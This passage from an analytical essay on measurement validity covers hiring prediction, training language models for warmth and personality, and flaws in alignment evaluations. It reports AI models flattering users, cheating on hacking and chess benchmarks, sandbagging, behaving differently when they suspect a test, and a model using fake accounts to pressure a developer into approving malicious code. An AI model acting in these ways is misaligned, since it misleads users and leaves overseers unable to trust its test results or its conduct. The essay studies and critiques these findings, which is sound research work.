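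A self-fulfilling score is harder to detect because it passes the usual check, which is whether scores correlate with later outcomes. Suppose an employer buys a program that assigns conscientiousness scores to 200 new employees at random. Managers give the 100 high scorers better projects and more coaching, and 70 of them are promoted within three years, compared with 40 of the others. The vendor could then truthfully publish a correlation of .30 between the random scores and promotion, which is higher than the .21 between a real conscientiousness questionnaire and job performance.

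*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, the score drifts away from the outcome, but in performative prediction the outcome can move towards the score, which improves measured accuracy. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that a company with enough influence can predict well either by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards what it predicted. A customer can't tell from accuracy figures alone which of the two happened.

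Calibration doesn't show whether a score predicts outcomes or causes them, either. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of success do succeed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions which influence outcomes can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the differences between people. The surest protection is to keep some scores hidden. If an employer hides a random half of the scores from managers and the correlation with promotion disappears in that half, managers were promoting people because of their scores.

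### A useful predictor with a poor construct

A predictor can still be useful without measuring a recognised construct. Cronbach and Meehl's test with blocks could be useful in this way, and so could a mislabelled score.

Nobody knows when such a predictor will stop working. If Calmline predicts complaints only because slow talkers tend to be senior staff who know the refund rules, the prediction will fail once junior staff learn to speak slowly or a new manager lets everyone approve refunds. A centre that knew why the score worked could foresee that either change would break it.

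An unexplained predictor is safest when people can't easily alter the signal, errors do little damage, and the organisation keeps comparing predictions with outcomes. A parcel company that predicts which vans will need repair meets these conditions fairly easily, since vans don't adjust to the model. A hiring program doesn't meet them if applicants can learn its scoring rules online and adjust their applications to match.

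### Predicting the outcome directly

A developer might accept all this and skip the construct, training the program on job performance itself rather than having it estimate conscientiousness as a predictor of performance. If a program's estimate of conscientiousness correlates .60 with the trait, and the trait correlates .21 with performance, the ceiling formula gives a correlation of .13 between the estimate and performance. A program trained on performance can also use anything else in an application, such as evidence of job knowledge.

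Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the best-known reply. Predictive optimization is their name for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. From a review of 387 documents they chose eight widely used systems, including HireVue's hiring software, and looked for seven flaws:

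1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The outcome in the data differs from the outcome people care about.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
4. Individual lives are hard to predict.
5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical changes can't fully correct this.
6. People have no effective way to contest a decision.
7. People adapt to the system.

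The second flaw is that job performance is also a construct, which the employer has to infer from a substitute in the data, such as sales, client ratings or whether a flight attendant stays for a year. A salesperson can close many sales while driving away customers and colleagues. Pay, the outcome in the MBA study, is another poor substitute. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) likewise applies validity theory to how developers formulate a prediction problem.

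Wang and colleagues also point out that HireVue trains its models on people who have already been hired, so the data don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. The paper concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers must justify each one.

That conclusion is too broad, partly because a small gap between data and goal may do little harm, even if Wang and colleagues are right that some gap will always remain. Audited insurance claims, for example, come close to what an insurer wants from its staff, so a model trained on them has a much better target than one trained on managers' ratings.

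The first flaw that Wang and colleagues describe also applies less strongly to hiring than to some of their other cases. They cite an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no social problem this simple, but hiring comes fairly close, since the employer mainly wants to know how well each applicant would do the job. A school that predicts which pupils will drop out also needs to know which kind of help would keep them there, and the prediction doesn't show that.

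The evidence on accuracy is more mixed than the reply suggests. Wang and colleagues quote AUC values of .68 to .81 for HireVue's models. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful employee above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so .50 is guessing. If half of the employees count as successful and scores follow bell curves, that range corresponds to correlations of about .31 to .53. Structured interviews average a correlation of .42. The two aren't strictly comparable, because HireVue's outcomes vary by industry and its figures come from people already in the job, but HireVue's results don't look like those of a method that cannot predict. For HireVue, Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial for four of the seven flaws, which they attribute to a lack of transparency and published research.

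Wang and colleagues mainly test whether these systems are as accurate, fair and efficient as developers claim. A system can fail that test and still be better than what it replaces. Unstructured interviews correlate with job performance at only .19, give applicants few grounds for appeal and reward people who have learned to perform in them. Wang and colleagues do consider alternatives, including a partial lottery, in which the employer sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among the applicants who meet it. A partial lottery would also supply the missing evidence, because an employer that filled one vacancy in ten this way would hire some people the model would have rejected and could then find out how they perform.

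## Language models trained to be warm, empathetic or to have a personality

An employer can eventually compare a hiring score with how employees perform, but a developer who wants a chatbot to be empathetic seldom has a similar check, because users rarely report whether a conversation helped them. The developer therefore needs something to score or imitate in each reply.

One way to make a model sound warm or empathetic is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect conversations, rewrite the replies in the desired manner and train the model to produce replies like them. The other is reinforcement learning, described earlier, in which developers train the model against a score for "empathy" or "helpfulness".

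Suppose a user writes that their landlord is keeping their deposit and that they feel sick about it. One reply sympathises for a paragraph and agrees that landlords always get away with it, while another sympathises in a sentence and explains how to reclaim the money. A measure based on comforting phrases would score the first reply higher. Raters might prefer either, depending on their mood and taste. To find out which reply benefits the user, someone would have to ask them a month later whether they got the deposit back and whether they are still worried.

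### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested the effects of training models for a style of wording. In April 2026, Nature published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, whose title no longer mentions empathy. The revised version defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so warmth in this sense is an impression that users form.

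The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations as if each came from the user's closest and most supportive friend. They told it to offer reassurance, validate feelings, use words such as "we" and leave the facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. Human raters found the trained models' replies warmer. Human ratings are the right check here because warmth is defined as an impression.

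The warm models had higher error rates than the original models, by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap in error rates was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer.

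Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any extra training would increase errors in the same way. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

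The experiment used the same very strong style in all replies, from those about code to those giving bad news. The warm and cold replies may also have differed in more than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect.

### A replication with a different control

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations themselves. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and used them to train three models that are small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, one on warm rewrites, and one on rewrites with a tone suited to the topic. The table gives averages across the three models, calculated from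 their results. The last test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

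Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones, so the warm wording did no extra harm in this experiment. The honesty averages are less informative because training on the original replies lowered honesty in two models and doubled it in the third.

The replication seriously challenges the first study but doesn't overturn it. It leaves open why cold training did so little damage in larger models. Two of its three accuracy tests were also multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors in open-ended answers. A model that tells a sad user the Earth is flat may still answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The replication's sycophancy test could hardly have detected any harm, because the models already sided with the user on 94–96% of items before training. A better test would be to train large models on original, warm and cold replies,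 then ask them open-ended questions, including some where the user suggests a wrong answer.

### User approval as a substitute for helpfulness

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

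OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

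Before the release, the automated test results were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

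A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, usually just after reading it. A user who plans to leave a secure job to sell a hopeless invention may give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and, six months later, regret quitting. The trial with users could not detect this problem because it relied on similar evidence, namely clicks, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. Its results therefore seemed to confirm the training signal, much as two crime-prediction programs can agree because both count arrests.

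A thumbs-down may be more useful than a thumbs-up, since OpenAI found that it usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. That is plausible, but the company changed several things at once, and its account includes no measurement of how much each one contributed. It has since promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

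### Empathy scores as rewards

Empathetic replies can't be checked against a correct answer. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common solution of using a rubric to supply the reward. It proposes that priorities change during the conversation, because a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, then practical advice. This describes support better than a fixed rubric does, but the reward still records a grader's opinion of the reply.

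Other researchers reward the model for its effect on a simulated user. *MICA* (2026) converts EMPA, a test of empathetic conversation, into a training environment. A program plays a user with hidden needs for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. It represents the needs as three numbers and measures their distance from zero. If the numbers are 3, 4 and 0, the distance is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. A reply that fully meets the first need reduces the distance to 4 and earns a reward for the improvement. *EIBench* (2026) uses a simulator that updates the user's negative emotion and relationship with the chatbot after each reply. The outcome of the whole conversation determines both a training reward and the benchmark score.

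In both systems, a program scores whether the simulated user feels better. If the simulator lowers its anger score whenever the chatbot agrees that the user's boss is a monster, the chatbot will learn to agree. Testing the chatbot with the same simulator would then give this habit a good score. A second simulator would detect some of these problems, but not those caused by errors that both simulators share.

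Shi and colleagues compared several empathy measures with human judgement. Their raters gave very different scores to the same reply but tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o matched the human choice in 78% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. SocioT Warmth, the automatic metric that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track warmth during training, matched it in 31%, which is worse than chance. This metric estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". It may still track warmth, but this result counts strongly against using it to measure empathy.

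A model's test score can also keep rising after its style has stopped being useful. Shi and colleagues gave a Llama model increasingly emotional instructions, the last of which made emotional connection its highest priority in every interaction. Its score on a counselling test rose from 3.47 to 4.69, while its accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 34%.

In a preliminary experiment, training one small Qwen model for empathy produced a similar trade-off. Its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. This was a single run, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

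None of these scores measures a user's wellbeing. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to the old or new version for a month. Some weeks later, it could ask both groups how they feel, whether they solved the problem they brought to the chatbot, and how often they see friends. The comparison matters because many people who seek help in a bad week will feel better later whatever the chatbot said.

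### Training toward a Big Five profile

Developers can use Big Five scores as ready-made targets for a model's personality. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained programs to write like people high or low in each trait, using 846,304 Facebook posts paired with their writers' Big Five scores. They used these programs to generate 100,000 short dialogues, then trained two Llama models on the dialogues.

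Li and colleagues then gave the models two personality questionnaires and a range of reasoning tests. On one questionnaire, the larger model averaged 5.0 out of 5 when trained to be high in a trait and 1.3 when trained to be low. Instructing the untrained model to be high or low in the trait gave 5.0 and 1.6. Models trained to be highly conscientious also did better on the reasoning tests than those trained to be low in the trait, averaging 60.9 and 56.9 for the larger model. Li and colleagues point out that this resembles findings in people. But neither set of tests measures whether a "conscientious" model checks its work or finishes a long task, which is probably what a customer would expect from the word.

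In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) train language models directly on a personality questionnaire. The developer picks a target from 0 to 100 for each trait, and a scoring key supplies the answers that fit it. A model with a target of 100 for extraversion, for example, learns to agree strongly that it is outgoing. On two questionnaires kept out of training, the models' scores correlated with their targets at .97 to .99.

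Cho and colleagues also had two chatbots with different targets talk to each other and asked judges which one showed more of a trait. Human judges were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did equally well with chatbots that used steering, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity directly. Yet on the same underlying model, the steered version's questionnaire scores correlated with the targets at no more than .45, compared with .99 for the trained version. Questionnaire scores are therefore a poor guide to which method makes a trait more visible in conversation. Training on questionnaires still helped, since AI judges' accuracy fell from 75% to 51% when it was left out of the method. People also rated the steered version's dialogue as much less natural, at 20 out of 100 compared with 68 for the trained version.

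A model can show a trait in conversation without acting on it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models' questionnaire scores for agreeableness rose sharply, but the models were no more likely to give up an answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed. A follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that personas made models' descriptions of themselves more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. Both studies used instructions to create the personas, and training might have a deeper effect.

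*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) found a stronger connection. The researchers gave 13 small models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had users state opinions and ask for agreement. In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed more often, with correlations of .22 to .87. The largest model showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −.48. The wide range of personas may explain part of the difference from Han's result, since telling a model to play a hostile critic effectively tells it to disagree. Most models also agreed with users less often when playing a persona than when playing none. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time without a persona and about 5% with one. An agreeable persona can therefore make a model more sycophantic than a hostile persona does, but less sycophantic than it is with no persona.

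### Weak constructs and weak measures

Warmth is a sound construct if it means the impression a reply makes, which people can rate directly. It becomes weak when a developer treats it as evidence that the model cares about the user or gives good advice. Helpfulness is also sound if it means the user ends up better off, but thumbs-up ratings measure it poorly.

Empathy is harder to classify. People can tell more empathetic replies from less empathetic ones, so perceived empathy is a usable target. However, what counts as empathy varies between settings, and a simulated user's mood is a poor substitute for a real person's. "Emotional intelligence" is a weaker single target because noticing distress, understanding its cause and calming someone down are different abilities. Developers would do better to name and test the ability their product needs.

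The Big Five are well supported as a description of people, but the claim that a Big Five profile governs a language model's behaviour is mostly unsupported. A games company that wants a character to sound outgoing can still use these methods and ask players whether they worked. A bank has no good reason to expect a chatbot that scores high on conscientiousness to make fewer mistakes.

### Separating warmth from flattery

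Developers can reasonably reply that none of this justifies making chatbots cold. A good doctor can give bad news kindly without changing the diagnosis, and a frightened patient may take in more of what a kind doctor says. Good character also includes honesty and patience, so developers can train a model for character without training it to agree with users.

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can make a model warm without making it less honest under pressure. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples with two versions of the replies. One version was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics and logic, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Across the three models, honesty under pressure averaged 50% before training, 35% after training on the uniformly warm version and 52% after training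 on the mixed one. Accuracy on medical questions and common misconceptions changed little with either version.

Despite the paper's title, the result also shows that tone can matter, since both versions used the same questions. The firm replies probably contained more corrections and fewer kind words, so the models may have learned to disagree as well as to sound less warm. That would suit a developer, but it means the experiment doesn't show the effect of tone alone.

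Sycophancy was harder to remove. After the mixed training, the Llama model still sided with the user on about 90% of test items, compared with 96% before. Telling GPT-4o-mini to put accuracy first, without the mixed training, raised its honesty under pressure from 12% to 66%, but it still sided with the user on 89% of the sycophancy items. The models given mixed training were also somewhat less empathetic than the uniformly warm versions, which scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across the three models and six empathy measures.

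Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. Developers who try this should measure warmth and accuracy in the same conversations, especially those in which a distressed user is wrong, because a model that is warm in counselling tests and accurate in exams may still confirm such a user's mistake.

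## Where alignment evaluations make the same mistake

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Adding one would have helped only if its score measured sycophancy. An alignment evaluation is meant to show, for example, whether an AI model is honest or tends to deceive or flatter. It can go wrong in the same ways as a personality score for job applicants, and readers of the results can check for five faults.

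| Fault | What to check |
|---|---|
| Undefined construct | Whether the test's makers state what counts as honesty, harm or cheating, and what does not |
| Borrowed human questionnaire | Whether anyone has shown that the questions work for models as they do for people |
| Score that follows something else | Whether models of equal general ability still get different scores |
| Mental terms read into behaviour | Whether a duller explanation predicts the same output |
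| Test that the model recognises | Whether the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |

### Benchmarks without an agreed definition

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how clearly benchmark makers state what their benchmarks measure. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out the less relevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522, kept 445 and recorded the same details about each.

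Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, because the term has many possible meanings or no clear one. Missing and contested definitions together affect about 59% of the articles. Presumably many of the same articles are among the 46.6% that offered no evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as little as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar, which is the usual check on convergent validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

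These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged .52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, so it provides little evidence about many of the evaluations that developers cite when they release a model.

Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the total, or about 36. Bean and colleagues single them out as often having contested definitions, and give harmlessness as an example. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. One benchmark might count any answer as harmful because the user could be planning an overdose, while another might count a refusal as harmful because the user could be a parent whose child has found the packet. A very cautious model would do well on the first and badly on the second, and both results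 would appear under "harmlessness".

Estimates of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) cheat can depend heavily on what counts as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares an audit by the security company Dreadnode with two earlier ones. The American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Dreadnode found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and used different methods, so definitions cannot explain the whole gap. But Dreadnode counted searching the internet for published solutions as cheating, and an auditor who considered that ordinary research would report a much lower figure from the same logs.

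### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers can avoid defining a new construct by borrowing a questionnaire that psychologists have already validated. They have given language models Big Five inventories, moral dilemmas, and tests for Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychologists calibrate a questionnaire on a particular population, so its scores may mean nothing outside that population. The paper compares this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

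Sühr and colleagues start from a standard model of how a trait affects the answer to one question:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + error

A question's loading is how strongly its answer is connected to the trait. A questionnaire has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference between the groups' scores may reflect the questions rather than the trait.

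To test this, Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 answered an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item loaded .60 on openness and much less on the other four traits. GPT-4 completed the questionnaire 100 times, with settings that let its answers vary. In its answers, the item loaded .25 on openness and .24 on neuroticism. Openness therefore explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

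The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the Big Five describe differences between people, while 100 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person filling in the same form 100 times. The occasional changes in that person's answers probably wouldn't group into five traits either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute, but they add that other set-ups, such as having the model play different characters, also failed to reproduce the human pattern.

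A model can also get a human-looking score by giving the same answer to every question. In one human sample, average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a model answers 4, "agree a little", to every question. It then agrees both that it is outgoing and that it is quiet. The scoring key reverses the second answer from 4 to 2, so the model's average for extraversion is 3, which falls within the range of the human averages. Lin cites research in which models did agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

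Tests of moral preferences have similar problems. One study presented GPT models with dilemmas and reported that they preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. According to Lin, other researchers later reversed many of these preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed the judgements. The order of the options can also affect results. Sühr and colleagues cite an experiment in which reordering them lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A developer who reports that a model values human life should therefore show that the result holds when the labels change.

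The strongest defence of these questionnaires comes from researchers who ran the checks that critics say are missing. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García and colleagues had models answer personality questionnaires while playing many different characters. They found that the scores of larger models trained to follow instructions were reliable and valid when the questions were asked in some ways. They could also shift the scores by telling a model which traits to show. Lin describes a study with more mixed results. The models' questionnaire scores matched the personalities the researchers had assigned and agreed to some extent with how people judged stories the models wrote, but in conversations about a task, the scores were only weakly related to the personality users perceived.

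The defence supports using a questionnaire to check whether a model has adopted an assigned character, which a games company might want to know. It gives much less support to using one as a safety test. In research mentioned by Sühr and colleagues, Jung and colleagues compared how models ranked on questionnaires for sexism, racism and morality with how they ranked on related tasks, and concluded that these questionnaires do not transfer to language models. A low sexism score would therefore be poor evidence that a model will treat men's and women's CVs alike. A developer can test that directly by swapping the names on the CVs.

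### Safety scores that follow general ability

Larger models trained on more data do better on most tests, including some that supposedly measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any work on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

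Developers can make this mistake when they report a model's score on a test of common misconceptions as a measure of honesty. The score measures accuracy, which is a different construct. A model that has learned more is more likely to know that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. An honest model would still fail if it had learned the myth, while a dishonest but well-informed model could pass.

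Agreement with other benchmarks is not enough to validate a new one. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new test of machine intelligence whose makers point out that models with high scores on existing tests also score well on theirs. If the existing tests mainly reflect how much computing went into training, this agreement suggests that the new one does too. The makers of an honesty test therefore also need discriminant evidence, which would show that the score can change while general ability stays the same or falls.

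Some newer tests do better on this check. In their experiments on warmth, Shi and colleagues used a test of honesty under pressure that does not penalize a model for ignorance. Training on replies with a tone suited to the topic raised the average score on this test while accuracy on trivia fell, so the test does not simply measure knowledge.

Conversely, a test of ability can partly measure misconduct. In Dreadnode's audit, 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks and passed 41.5% of them on average before anyone told them not to cheat. Kouremetis then removed the passes that involved cheating, such as reading the answer from one of the test system's files. The average fell to 26.1%, and some models' original scores had been up to five times too high. A customer choosing a model by its original score would have been selecting partly for a willingness to cheat.

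### The dispute over scheming

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Several papers report early signs of it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They take the risk of scheming seriously but argue that the evidence is too weak to support strong claims either way.

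The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people thought she had invented a phrase. Nobody had counted how often such combinations arose by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim had also learned that making many signs quickly tended to get him food.

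Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the evidence on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Accounts often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In research on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. That result is equally consistent with the model following instructions.

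Other experiments give a model two conflicting goals inside an alarming story. For example, the model might be told to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, the researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a control with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavers just as much between desserts, the shutdown experiment has measured how models handle contradictory instructions.

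They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" that attribute beliefs and wishes to a model. In one experiment, a model wrote favourable comments for a car company when asked to, then did not mention this when an auditor asked about unethical requests. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, although the model may not have classed the request as unethical. It would have been plainer to report that the model omitted the request and to leave the explanation to further tests.

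A recent chess experiment gave a different result once a control defined a key term. Earlier researchers had reported that models cheat against Stockfish, a powerful chess program, and that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In a newer version, the model is told that the game tests "your ability", and a chess program is available on the same computer. Hoang found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. Astra read the definition and used the program in none of five attempts.

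Five attempts is a small sample: even if Astra still cheated 45% of the time, it would get through five games without cheating about once in 20 tries. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance. Hoang's explanation is that a model trained to use tools may reasonably count them as part of its ability. Another explanation is that Astra took advantage of an unclear rule and stopped when the rule became clear. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for safety. Hoang's explanation also does not fully account for why Astra never mentioned the program.

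Researchers who run such tests can answer some of these criticisms. Those who reported that a model traded shares on an insider tip and then misled its manager described their experiment as an existence proof and made no claim about how often this happens. That is a reasonable aim, because a product with millions of users will meet many unusual situations, and a safety engineer wants to know whether a model can be pushed into blackmail at all. An existence proof becomes misleading when other people cite it as evidence of what models usually do.

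An incident at AISI in July 2026 provides a different kind of evidence, because nobody had written a story to tempt the model. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

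Unlike in the chess experiment, the model was asked directly, and its answers make a simple misunderstanding less likely. Whether the incident counts as scheming is still unclear, since the model was pursuing a hacking task that people had given it and may have had no goal of its own. AISI can act on the result without settling that, because a model that deceives bystanders to finish a task needs tighter restrictions whatever its motives.

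### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its good behaviour then shows only how it acts when it suspects a test, so the developer needs further evidence before expecting the same behaviour in use. Monitoring the model after release may not make up for this because, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

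Job applicants who adjust their answers for an AI assessor create a similar gap, but employers can see how the people they hire behave later. With a model, evaluators can compare the cases where it suspected a test with those where it did not. But if it suspected a test in 95% of 1,000 cases, only 50 would be left for comparison. Those 50 might also differ in other ways, such as by being shorter or more like everyday requests.

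Suspecting a test is also different from acting on the suspicion. Summerfield and colleagues criticised a study that credited models with "evaluation awareness" because they could tell whether a transcript came from a test. Classifying transcripts of other conversations doesn't show that a model applies the distinction to its own situation. Anthropic's newer method comes closer to showing this. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made.

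Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That estimate is the most important missing number, because the audit is still informative if the model merely became more polite, but understates the risk if the model avoided actions it would otherwise have taken.

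Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 was wrong about the simulation, so a model's belief that nobody would get hurt is not a good reason to dismiss a bad result. Suspicion of a test therefore weakens a good result more than a bad one.

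Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects improved training or the models' awareness of the test. Both explanations predict the same good scores, so more tests of the same kind would not show which is correct.

### What researchers can do with a model but not with a person

AI researchers have an advantage over people who study learning styles or emotion recognition. A pupil who has learned about volcanoes from diagrams can't unlearn them and try again with a recording, so education researchers have to compare different pupils. AI researchers can restart a model from exactly the same state each time. They can give it a task a thousand times, change one word, repeat the test, and attribute any consistent difference to that word.

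Researchers can also change the model. Sühr and colleagues suggest giving all models extra training on a test's format, so that differences in preparation no longer affect the comparison. A researcher could also train one copy of a model to hide its mistakes and another to admit them, then see whether their scores on an honesty test differ. This would directly check whether honesty affects the scores, as Borsboom and colleagues require of a valid test. Researchers can seldom vary honesty on purpose in people.

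Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic's readings of test awareness depend on someone deciding that a certain pattern of activity means "this is a test", so they are not the objective instrument that emotion researchers lack, though they may look like it. That label is a claim about a construct and needs its own evidence, such as showing that suppressing the pattern changes how the model behaves.

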